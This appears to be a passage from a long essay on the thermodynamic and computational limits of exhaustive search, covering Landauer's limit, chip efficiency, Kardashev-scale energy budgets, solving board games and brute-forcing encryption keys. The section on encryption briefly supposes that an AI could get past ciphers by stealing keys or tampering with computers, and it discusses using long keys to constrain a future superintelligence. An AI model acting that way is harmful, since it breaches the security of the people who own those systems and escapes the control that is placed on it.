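Levin's bound gives the number of steps a search may need. Özkural's version turns steps into energy, but leaves open how little energy a step can use. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for any step that destroys information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer erasing one bit must give off, on average, at least

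*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this *Landauer limit* comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, would pay for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Even so, exhaustive search can run through a large energy budget.

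### Why erasing a bit costs energy

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, explain the limit with a one-bit memory. A tiny particle in water at temperature *T* sits in one of two wells. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. When the particle is equally likely to be in either well, the memory's entropy is *k* ln 2.

Resetting the memory to 0 means forcing the particle into the left well, wherever it started. Only one state is then possible, so the entropy of the memory falls from *k* ln 2 to zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the entropy of the water must rise by at least *k* ln 2. Water at temperature *T* gains entropy *Q*/*T* when it absorbs heat *Q*, so the reset must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

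This argument applies to memory made of any material, so no new material can lower the limit. The heat comes from losing information. Physicists call an operation *logically irreversible* if its output does not determine its input. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, is logically irreversible because an output of 0 leaves three possible inputs. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release.

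A machine that already has a record of the bit can also reset it without giving off heat, by using one procedure for a 0 and another for a 1. But the record takes up memory, and erasing it gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. The same reasoning resolved an old puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a "demon" that watches the molecules of a gas and lets the fast ones through a trapdoor to one side, which creates a temperature difference without any work. Charles Bennett and Oliver Penrose independently pointed out that the demon must eventually clear its memory, which produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed.

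### Measuring the heat of one bit

Some physicists and philosophers doubted these arguments, and nobody could test them for about fifty years because the heat involved is so small. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, tested them by calculating the work from a particle's path instead of measuring the heat directly.

Their memory was a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, drifting in a film of water. A camera located the particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer then applied voltages that pushed it as if it were in a landscape with two wells, 5 micrometres apart. The barrier between the wells was 13 *kT* high, enough to make accidental crossings very rare. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier, tilted the landscape towards the right well, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The particle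 always ended up on the right. In a control experiment they left out the tilt, so the particle ended up on either side at random and no information was lost.

Fast cycles took extra work, which was inversely proportional to the length of the cycle. Extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles, Jun and colleagues found that erasure takes 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*, compared with a predicted *kT* ln 2, or 0.693 *kT*. The control took 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT*, compared with a predicted zero. Some individual erasures took less work than the limit, which is consistent with the theory because the limit applies to the average.

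The control makes the experiment especially convincing because both procedures moved the same particle in nearly the same way, but only the one that erased information required work that did not disappear at low speed. However, the calculation covers only the work done on the particle. In 15 seconds, the typical time the particle took to drift between the wells, the laser that lit it emitted more than 10¹⁹ times the energy of the Landauer limit. The experiment confirms the limit, but it does not show how to build a computer that comes near it.

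Bérut and colleagues had run an earlier test with a silica bead two micrometres wide, held by a laser. Their full procedure put the bead in the correct well at most about 95% of the time. Incomplete erasure requires less energy, and at 95% reliability the theoretical minimum falls from 0.69 *kT* to 0.49 *kT*. They therefore had to correct for the failures, whereas Jun and colleagues achieved complete erasure.

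*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) tested Landauer's principle on tiny magnets, which are closer to practical memory devices than the beads used earlier. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, studied two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. Their measurements agreed with a more general relation between entropy and energy that includes Landauer's result as a special case, although they did not erase a bit.

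### How far chips are from the limit

Current chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) puts the energy of one switch of a high-performance logic gate at 0.65 femtojoules (6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules) in 2023. That is about 230,000 times the limit at 300 K. An industry roadmap projects 0.33 femtojoules from 2033, still about 115,000 times the limit.

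The gap is wider for complete systems. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre built from its Vera Rubin processors at 7 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10¹² operations per joule. Comparing this with the limit requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest about ten in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from the organisation Forethought. An operation that takes in two eight-bit numbers and returns one loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. At ten bits per operation, the limit would allow 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about five million times what the Vera Rubin data centre achieves.

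Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a switch needs 10 to 100 times the energy of the Landauer limit to hold its state against thermal noise. CMOS, the technology in almost all of today's chips, then loses most of that energy as heat each time a switch changes state.

Wiring is another cause. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, switching a gate takes 0.1 to 100 femtojoules, sending a bit across a chip takes about 600, and sending it to another chip takes 1,000 to 10,000. Shrinking transistors reduces the energy they use but hardly changes the energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire. Allowing for switching, wiring and leakage, Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency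 of chips in 2023. The estimate is very uncertain, since their estimate for switching alone spans more than three orders of magnitude.

Working machinery can get much closer to the limit. According to Gurses, a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, uses about 22 *kT* of energy per bit of the sequence it follows, or 32 times the Landauer limit. The comparison is inexact because copying from a template does not strictly require a minimum amount of energy per bit.

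Computing has gained far more from greater efficiency than from greater power. Gurses finds that the energy per switch has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, enough to extend an exhaustive search by 39 bits with the same energy. World energy supply grew sixfold over the same period, which adds less than three bits. But only about 18 doublings of efficiency remain between the 2023 gate and the Landauer limit. If computations per joule kept doubling every 2.6 years, as in recent decades, chips would reach the limit in about 46 years. After that, more erasures would require more power or colder surroundings.

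### The Kardashev scale

The *Kardashev scale* ranks civilisations by how much power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to guide searches for radio signals from other civilisations. According to *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković 2016), a Type I civilisation was at about humanity's level at the time, using 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation would use the whole output of its star, and a Type III would use energy on the scale of its galaxy.

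These steps are enormous, so in 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested intermediate values. In the usual form of Sagan's formula, a civilisation that uses *P* watts has the rank

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10.

This sets Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶, so each type has ten billion times the power of the one before. These round numbers are conventions. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth.

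The world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which gives humanity a rank of 0.73 on Sagan's scale. Reaching Type I would take about 500 times as much power.

Dividing the energy a civilisation uses in a year by the Landauer limit gives the largest number of bits it could erase in that year. For humanity, 6 × 10²⁰ joules divided by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules is 2.1 × 10⁴¹, or about 2¹³⁷. The table repeats the calculation for each Kardashev type. Its last column shows how many candidate answers each civilisation could test if each test erased a million bits.

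| Civilisation | Power (watts) | *K* | Erasures in one year at 300 K | Candidates tested in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 2¹³⁷ | 2¹¹⁷ |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 2¹⁴⁶ | 2¹²⁶ |
| Type II | 10²⁶ | 2 | 2¹⁸⁰ | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| Type III | 10³⁶ | 3 | 2²¹³ | 2¹⁹³ |

Each step up the Kardashev scale multiplies a civilisation's power by ten billion but lets it search only 33 more bits. Going from a planet's power to a galaxy's adds 66 bits, about as much information as eight or nine characters of ordinary text. A search lasting 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, would cover 34 more bits than a one-year search, slightly more than a full step on the scale adds.

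The table assumes perfect devices and no other use for the energy, and it leaves out two practical problems. The first is waste heat. Gurses calculates that a radiator with the Earth's surface area, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would run at 260 K while radiating 10¹⁶ watts plus the sunlight it absorbs. At 10¹⁹ watts it would run at 769 K, so a civilisation using that much power would have to spread into space or accept less efficient computing.

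The other problem is distance. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a galaxy-wide search might find the answer within a year but take tens of thousands of years to deliver it. A Type III civilisation could search the candidates in parallel, but it could not react quickly to what distant machines found.

### What 100 missing bits would cost

Levin's bound and the Landauer limit together put a price on a scientific search. Suppose that physicists know everything about a theory except 100 bits, and that checking one candidate against the existing data takes a million erasures. At ten erasures per operation, this pays for about 100,000 arithmetic operations, a fairly modest calculation. The whole search would use

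2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ J,

which is about one terawatt-hour (TWh). Humanity uses that much energy every three minutes or so. It is also what the world's data centres draw in about 18 hours, going by Gurses's figure for 2025.

With present-day logic gates, each erasure would use about 230,000 times as much energy. The search would take roughly 820 exajoules of electricity, more than the world's total energy supply in 2025. Whether humanity would have enough energy for this search therefore depends on how far its hardware is from the limit.

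With 500 bits unknown, more efficient hardware would not make the search feasible. Even at the Landauer limit, it would take about 10¹³⁶ joules, which a Type III civilisation would need some 3 × 10⁹² years to supply. The most extreme machine that Gurses considers, an "ultimate technology" that no real system could reach, could not complete the search either. It would run at the highest power that physicists conjecture a single system can have and send its entropy into an enormous, extremely cold black hole, but it would erase only about 2³⁷² bits in a year.

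These energy figures apply only to blind search. If an experiment could confirm the 500 bits in five separate blocks of 100, the total would fall to about five TWh. Finding a way to split the problem like this would help far more than controlling the energy of a galaxy.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and computing does not always require erasure. In 1973 Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in logically reversible steps, keeping enough information to undo each one. After copying out the answer, the machine runs the calculation backwards, which restores its memory to the starting state without erasing anything.

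A reversible machine could search in the same way, testing a candidate, running the test backwards if the candidate failed, and moving on to the next. In principle it would have to erase only errors and results that were no longer needed. The limits in the table of erasures therefore apply only to machines that erase bits as they go, and exhaustive search itself has no minimum energy per candidate.

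Some experiments support this. The control procedure of Jun and colleagues used almost no energy at low speed, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge without erasing known information used much less energy than *kT* ln 2. Neither setup is a working computer, though. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate for CMOS because chipmakers would have to substantially redesign their devices.

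Reversible computing also needs more time and hardware to save energy. If the energy lost per step is proportional to the speed, as the extra work was in Jun's experiment, then a machine running ten times slower loses a tenth as much energy per step and uses a hundredth of the power. A hundred such machines would use as much power as the original and complete ten times as many steps in the same time. So with the same power, a hundred times as much hardware adds only 3.3 bits to the search.

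A computer that corrects its errors also has to erase the record of them, which takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit. A very long reversible search would therefore need extremely reliable parts.

### A limit on speed

Even a perfectly reversible computer can take only so many steps per second. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin (a different person from Leonid Levin) proved that a system with energy *E* can pass through at most

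2*E* / π*ħ*

distinct states per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule allows up to 6 × 10³³ steps a second.

This bound concerns the energy a machine contains, whereas the Landauer limit concerns the energy it gives off. As Gurses notes, a reversible device can recover the energy afterwards, so the theorem sets no minimum on the energy a computation uses up. It does limit how fast a given amount of matter can compute. A computer that could use all the energy in one kilogram of its mass (*E* = *mc*²) could take about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second, or 2¹⁹³ a year, but nobody has any idea how to build one.

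Lloyd applied the same theorem to all the energy in the observable universe over its whole history and estimated that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations. The blind 500-bit search needs about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ tests on a non-quantum computer, so even reversible computing cannot make it feasible.

### Colder surroundings

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so computing in colder surroundings should take less energy. Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, because the refrigerator needs energy to pump the heat out to a warmer place. If a machine erases a bit at 4 K but releases the heat at 300 K, the total energy needed is at least *kT* ln 2 with *T* equal to 300 K.

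Refrigerated chips can still be more efficient overall than ordinary ones if their devices use much less energy. Gurses cites superconducting logic that uses 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per component at 4.2 K, below the Landauer limit at room temperature. Including the refrigerator raises energy use to between 30 and 30,000 times that limit, depending on the device and the cooling plant, compared with about 230,000 times for ordinary gates.

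To gain from a lower temperature, a civilisation has to release its heat somewhere cold. The coldest place generally available is the sky, which radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps at 2.725 K. Going from 300 K to 2.725 K would cut the minimum energy per erasure by a factor of 110, a gain of about seven bits. But cold objects radiate very weakly, so a cold radiator has to be huge. For a Type II civilisation, Gurses calculates that a spherical radiator at 300 K would be slightly smaller than the Earth's orbit around the Sun. At 3 K its radius would be about a quarter of a light-year, and it could never reach 2.725 K, because at that temperature it would absorb as much heat as it gave off.

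In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued that, because the background radiation cools as the universe expands, a civilisation that saved its energy until the distant future could perform about 10³⁰ times as many erasures with it. This would be equivalent to 100 bits of search, or three steps on the Kardashev scale. They suggested such waiting as a possible explanation for why nobody has seen aliens, who might be dormant until the universe is colder.

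Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such advantage. They objected that the proposal assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by heating the background radiation. The universe already contains vast amounts of matter that is more ordered than it has to be. A civilisation can transfer unwanted entropy to that matter now, and each bit erased uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

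The reply seems right, because the second law requires a computer to get rid of entropy but not to radiate it away. Gurses states more generally that the number of erasures per second cannot exceed the rate at which a civilisation disposes of entropy, divided by *k* ln 2. Releasing heat, which removes entropy equal to the energy divided by the temperature, is only one way to do this. The numbers in the Kardashev table hold for a civilisation that releases heat at 300 K, and one with a large stock of highly ordered matter could exceed them.

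### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far AI could improve before physical limits stop it. They measure this improvement in orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with how well the software uses it. They describe the work as a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods or conclusions.

They expect current technology to improve the energy efficiency of chips by about two orders of magnitude, based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and by about six in total if chips approach the Landauer limit. They estimate that AI's share of world electricity could grow about a hundredfold and that solar energy captured on Earth could increase the total supply another 3,000 times, which together would give AI about five orders of magnitude more power. Collecting all the Sun's output would add roughly nine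 more.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Bits of exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Chips approaching the Landauer limit | 6 | 20 |
| Power available on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| Solar power from space | 9 | 30 |
| All hardware | 20 | 66 |

If blind searches are limited to 100 bits today, all these improvements could raise the limit to about 166 bits, or about 137 on Earth alone. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that reversible computing could raise these figures, but the calculation gives no reason to expect that hardware alone will make blind searches over several hundred bits practical.

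Davidson and colleagues also expect software to contribute about 13 orders of magnitude, and this figure is the least certain. They started from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. From this they inferred that AI training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. They then added 4 to 12 orders because human brains learn from poor data and have biological constraints that machines do not share. Thirteen is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 17.

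Thirteen orders of magnitude would equal 43 bits if they came from testing more candidates. But better software helps mainly by skipping candidates that are unlikely to work. How many it can skip depends on what it has learned about the problem, as in Achille and Soatto's theorem.

### The energy cost of a measurement

Experiments produce information that someone has to store and eventually erase, so they have a thermodynamic cost too. Rao (2025), in *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation*, models automated science as a repeated cycle in which a system measures something, updates its beliefs and clears its working memory. If a measurement gives *I* bits of information about the question, and its outcome has an entropy of *H* bits, Rao's minimum for the work in one cycle is

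*kT* ln 2 × (*I* + *H*).

A measurement can record far more information than bears on the theory being tested. A photograph might contain a million unpredictable bits, only one of which is relevant. Storing and erasing the whole photograph would take at least a million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Discarding irrelevant detail before recording it would save energy, and choosing a measurement that doesn't produce that detail would be better still.

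Rao's formula may overestimate the energy needed, because it includes energy for measuring as well as for erasing. Bennett had shown that a measurement can in principle take no work, which would leave only the energy needed to erase its outcome. A measurement cannot provide more information than its outcome contains, so removing the energy for measuring at most halves the total and hardly affects the comparison with search.

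Suppose that physicists could find the 100 missing bits of their theory with 100 perfect yes-or-no measurements, each halving the number of remaining candidates. By Rao's formula, recording and erasing the results would take at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Finding the same bits by exhaustive search would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, about 6 × 10³³ times as much. In principle, then, measurement takes far less energy than exhaustive search, if a suitable experiment exists.

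Rao uses the same formula to derive two limits on what a research programme can learn. When energy is scarce, the available work limits the number of bits the programme can learn. When energy is plentiful, the programme eventually removes all its initial uncertainty, and using more energy yields no more information. Rao also compares general-purpose and specialised research systems in a simple numerical model. The general-purpose system did best when all the systems had the same overheads, but specialised systems could do better if their overheads were lower. Rao chose the overheads by hand, so the model cannot show which arrangement would work better in real laboratories.

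Actual experiments require far more than Rao's minimum, because the formula covers only the handling of information. It leaves out intrinsic time and the energy needed to produce the event under study, which is almost all the energy used in a particle collider.

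## Board games and encryption keys: exhaustive search against a fixed energy budget

Exhaustive search applies most literally to subjects with known rules and a finite number of questions. Board games are the clearest examples, since each has a fixed number of possible positions and a large enough computer could work out the result of every one. Guessing an encryption key is similar, because the key is one of a fixed number of values and a computer can quickly test each guess.

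### Solving checkers

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the project took 18 years.

A game can be solved at three levels. An *ultra-weak* solution gives the result of perfect play without showing how to achieve it. A *weak* solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, and a *strong* solution gives the result of every position that can arise. Schaeffer and colleagues found a weak solution. Their program never loses from the normal starting position, but if its opponent blunders, the proof does not always show how to win.

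The researchers worked from both ends of a checkers game. At the end of the game, a player with the only piece left on the board has won. Play from any two-piece position either leads to such a win or repeats itself, which makes a draw. The researchers worked backwards in this way up to ten pieces, building a table of 39 trillion positions that they compressed into 237 gigabytes. Players must capture when they can, so games quickly get down to ten pieces, where the table gives the result.

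Other programs searched forwards from the starting position until they reached the table. Once such a search finds one good reply to a move, it can ignore the other replies. In the best case, this method, called alpha-beta search, examines only about the square root of the number of positions in the full tree of moves.

Building the table for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996, and the project then stopped because the rest was still too hard. In 2001, faster computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of all possible positions. Without the tables it would have needed about 10²¹, even on assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues call unreasonably optimistic.

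Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) presents a weak solution showing that it is also a draw with perfect play. The search examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, about one in seven billion. Much of this work went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, because a proof has to establish even obvious wins.

### The energy bill

Chess is far larger. *On the number of chess positions* (Tromp) describes checking a million random arrangements of pieces, of which about 5.6% could arise in a legal game. This gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, accurate to within about 1%. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) calculates the exact number of legal positions in Go, which is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰.

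The table applies the Landauer limit at 300 K to visiting every position once, or trying every key, assuming 1,000 bit erasures per position or key. This is a low estimate, since writing down a chess position alone takes 149 bits.

| Search | Candidates | Least energy (joules) | Type I civilisation | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10³ | under a second | under a second | under a second |
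| Othello | 10²⁸ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | under a second | under a second | under a second |
| 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 27 hours | under a second | under a second |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 4,400 years | 14 seconds | under a second |
| 256-bit key | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁹ | 10³⁶ years | 10²⁶ years | 10¹⁶ years |
| Go | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁵² | 10¹²⁹ years | 10¹¹⁹ years | 10¹⁰⁹ years |

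A civilisation with a star's power could go through every chess position in seconds, or in about four hours if each position took a million erasures. Neither a galaxy's power nor reversible computing would be enough for Go, because it has 10⁵⁰ times as many positions as Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations in cosmic history.

The table shows the energy needed for exhaustive search, but researchers solved checkers and Othello without visiting every position. In both games, the number of positions searched was very roughly the total number raised to the power of two thirds. Two smaller games can hardly establish that chess follows the same pattern, but if it does, a weak solution would require searching about 10³⁰ positions. Takizawa's software examined about 36 million positions a second on a 3-gigahertz processor core. If each core used five watts, the chess search would take about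 200 years' worth of the world's current energy supply. The 200-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues think possible for ordinary chips would cut that to about one year's worth. Takizawa expects that solving chess may need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

The same pattern would leave Go with about 10¹¹⁴ positions, still far too many to search with a galaxy's energy. Go might still be solvable, because a proof can sometimes replace the search. In Hex, for example, the game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, so both players would win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy on a board of any size, though nobody knows what it is on large boards.

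Tromp and Farnebäck's count of Go positions is another example of such a shortcut. Their method builds up the board piece by piece, keeping track only of what matters at the boundary, instead of listing every position. By their formula, this takes about 10²⁰ steps for a full board, ignoring a constant factor. It gives an exact count of about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, but counting them is much easier than working out who wins.

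### Room for the answers

A strong solution in table form also has to be stored. In late 2025, the chess site Lichess received a table covering 5 × 10¹⁴ positions with eight pieces, which filled 63 tebibytes, a little over one bit per position. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the data crossed the Atlantic on three hard drives. The table covers only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and even a complete eight-piece table is "not on the horizon".

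Three such drives weigh about two kilograms. At the same storage density, a table of every legal chess position would weigh about as much as the Sun. With one silicon atom per bit, it would have about a three-thousandth of the mass of the Moon, so a Type II civilisation might be able to build it. A Go table would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

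Compression can save space when many positions share a pattern. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a complete table for Connect Four, produced using a data structure that handles whole sets of positions at once. Researchers had believed such a table infeasible. A weak solution needs much less space because a program can recalculate most of it on demand. For checkers, the researchers stored only about ten million positions from the forward search, and the program takes about two minutes to work out a missing line.

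### Keys and quantum search

A *symmetric cipher* scrambles a message with a secret key, and the receiver needs the same key to unscramble it. The most widely used one is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An attacker who knows part of a message can try keys until one reproduces that part.

At the Landauer limit, trying all 128-bit keys would take about as much energy as humanity uses in 20 months. With present-day logic gates, it would take as much as humanity uses in nearly 400,000 years. A 256-bit key needs 2¹²⁸ times as many tests. Even at the Landauer limit, a Type III civilisation would need all its power for nearly a million times the age of the universe to run them. Reversible computing could in principle avoid this energy use, and 2²⁵⁶ tests is well within Lloyd's budget of operations, but the machine would have to be almost free of errors.

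Quantum computers have a better way to search. In 1996 Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, found a quantum algorithm that picks out the right candidate among *N* in about

(π/4) × √*N*

tests. The computer starts in a combination of all *N* candidates, each with an *amplitude* of 1/√*N*. The chance of observing a candidate is the square of its amplitude, so at first the right one has a chance of only 1/*N*. Each test acts on the whole combination and at first adds about 2/√*N* to the amplitude of the right answer. After about √*N* tests, that amplitude is close to one, and the computer will almost certainly produce the right answer when someone reads it out.

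Grover's algorithm effectively halves the length of an encryption key. A 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ tests and a 256-bit key about 2¹²⁸, so doubling the key length cancels the advantage. The tests have to run one after another, so at a million tests a second, a quantum computer would need about 460,000 years to find a 128-bit key. A hundred quantum computers would search only ten times faster than one, whereas a hundred ordinary computers would make an ordinary search a hundred times faster.

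Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidates needs at least on the order of √*N* tests to search *N* candidates. An algorithm that exploits a pattern in the problem can be far faster. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm, for example, uses a repeating pattern in the arithmetic of large numbers to factor them in polynomial time. A large quantum computer could therefore break RSA encryption, which relies on factoring being hard, but AES with a 256-bit key should remain secure.

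### Omohundro's 500-bit argument

A blind search over 500 bits exceeds Lloyd's budget for the whole universe. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this to encryption in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (2014), using a version of the budget with 10¹²² operations, or about 2⁴⁰⁶. A key of 84 letters, digits and symbols would be too long to search. Omohundro sees this as good news for safety, because it means people can build systems today that will still constrain a future superintelligence.

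The argument holds for ordinary computers, but Omohundro mistakenly applies it to the universe "used as a massive quantum computer". Grover's algorithm would need only about 2²⁵⁰ tests, far fewer than 2⁴⁰⁶. To rule out quantum search by the same count, a key would have to be longer than about 812 bits, but the added bits would require almost no extra computation from the defender. More importantly, the argument assumes that the attacker has to use brute force, a condition Omohundro states in passing.

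### Does complexity theory limit AI?

Some writers conclude from examples like these that hard problems will limit any intelligence. *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues from complexity theory that a superintelligence would face problems it cannot solve efficiently, just as people do. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives everyday examples of such problems, including scheduling meetings and planning errands.

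The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can infer little from these theorems about what an AI can achieve. Most of them concern the worst case, exact answers, and methods that work for every input. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 locations, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. They have also found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which is enough for anyone who only needs a good route.

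Games support Gwern's case. Programs play Go better than any human, although nobody has solved the game and exhaustive search will never solve it. They only need to make better moves than their opponents, not the best move in every position, and small advantages add up over a game.

Complexity theory is also of little help in judging how hard a single problem is. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to play perfect chess on an *n*-by-*n* board grows exponentially with *n*. Their proof unconditionally rules out a fast general method, but a clever program might still solve ordinary chess as soon as next year. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about individual cases of NP-hard problems, which may have some regularity a solver can exploit.

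Gwern seems right about most practical goals. In the comments on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard*, its author mostly agreed, and settled for calling complexity a "soft limit". But Gwern's replies depend on replacing the problem with an easier one, which isn't always possible. A chess move can be nearly as good as the best one, but an AES key with 127 of its 128 bits correct decrypts a message to gibberish. Gwern points out that spies usually get around ciphers by stealing keys or tampering with computers. An AI could do that too, but it would get the message without solving the cipher.

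### Ciphers without a pattern

Relying on average cases doesn't help an attacker much either, because cryptographers try to make every key equally hard to find. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, explains that designers of symmetric ciphers try to remove any pattern that would let an attacker simplify the calculation. They do this by alternating operations that don't fit together mathematically and repeating them over many rounds. Most public-key schemes have a clean mathematical structure, which lets cryptographers prove things about them but also gives attackers something to exploit.

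Recent AI results fit this distinction. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack uses a previously unknown symmetry of the lattice and breaks the smallest version of HAWK in under four hours on a 96-core server. Aumasson reports that the attack lowers the estimated security of a larger version from 128 bits to at most 108, so breaking it takes about a million times less computation.

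The other attack was on a weakened form of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous attack, a gain of eight to ten bits, but remains impractical. Claude found no attack on the full cipher. The best published attack by human cryptographers on full AES-128 saves only about two bits out of 128.

A scheme can have structure and still be hard to break. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a method, found by an unreleased Claude model, for attacking the new lattice-based encryption standards with a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, well beyond Omohundro's budget for the universe. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced discoveries that may matter more. Unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses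 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies called for a faster move to the new standards, which are unaffected. Those standards replace older public-key schemes, so the weaknesses are presumably in those schemes and not in AES.

Aumasson is confident that language models won't break the established symmetric ciphers, partly because experts have already spent thousands of hours trying. That is weaker evidence about an idealised AI, which would not overlook an idea that people had missed. The ciphers' deliberate lack of structure is a better reason for confidence, but nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut. A general proof that such ciphers are secure for keys of every length would also settle P versus NP. The energy figures for 128-bit and 256-bit keys therefore give the energy needed for the best known attack, to within a few bits.

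## Mathematics: searchable proofs and undecidable questions

Mathematics suits machines because, unlike a well-designed cipher, it is full of patterns. Nobody has to wait for an experiment, so the intrinsic time is close to zero, and a computer can check any proof written out in full. Computation and the energy it takes are therefore the only resources that matter. But logicians have proved that no AI could answer every mathematical question, however much computation and energy it had.

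### Turning proof into search

A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. To prove in the checker Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user enters this statement as a goal. Writing the two numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* changes the goal to showing that 2*a* + 2*b* is twice a whole number, and rewriting the sum as 2(*a* + *b*) completes the proof. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately. It also translates the finished proof into elementary steps, which a small program called the kernel checks one by one.

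Proving a theorem then becomes a search for a series of steps that leaves no goals open. A machine can try millions of series without a person to judge them. Lean also checks each intermediate result, or *lemma*, separately, so a machine can find a long proof in pieces, which takes far less searching than finding it all at once. But Lean can confirm only that a lemma is true, not that it will help prove the theorem, so the search must also include choosing useful lemmas.

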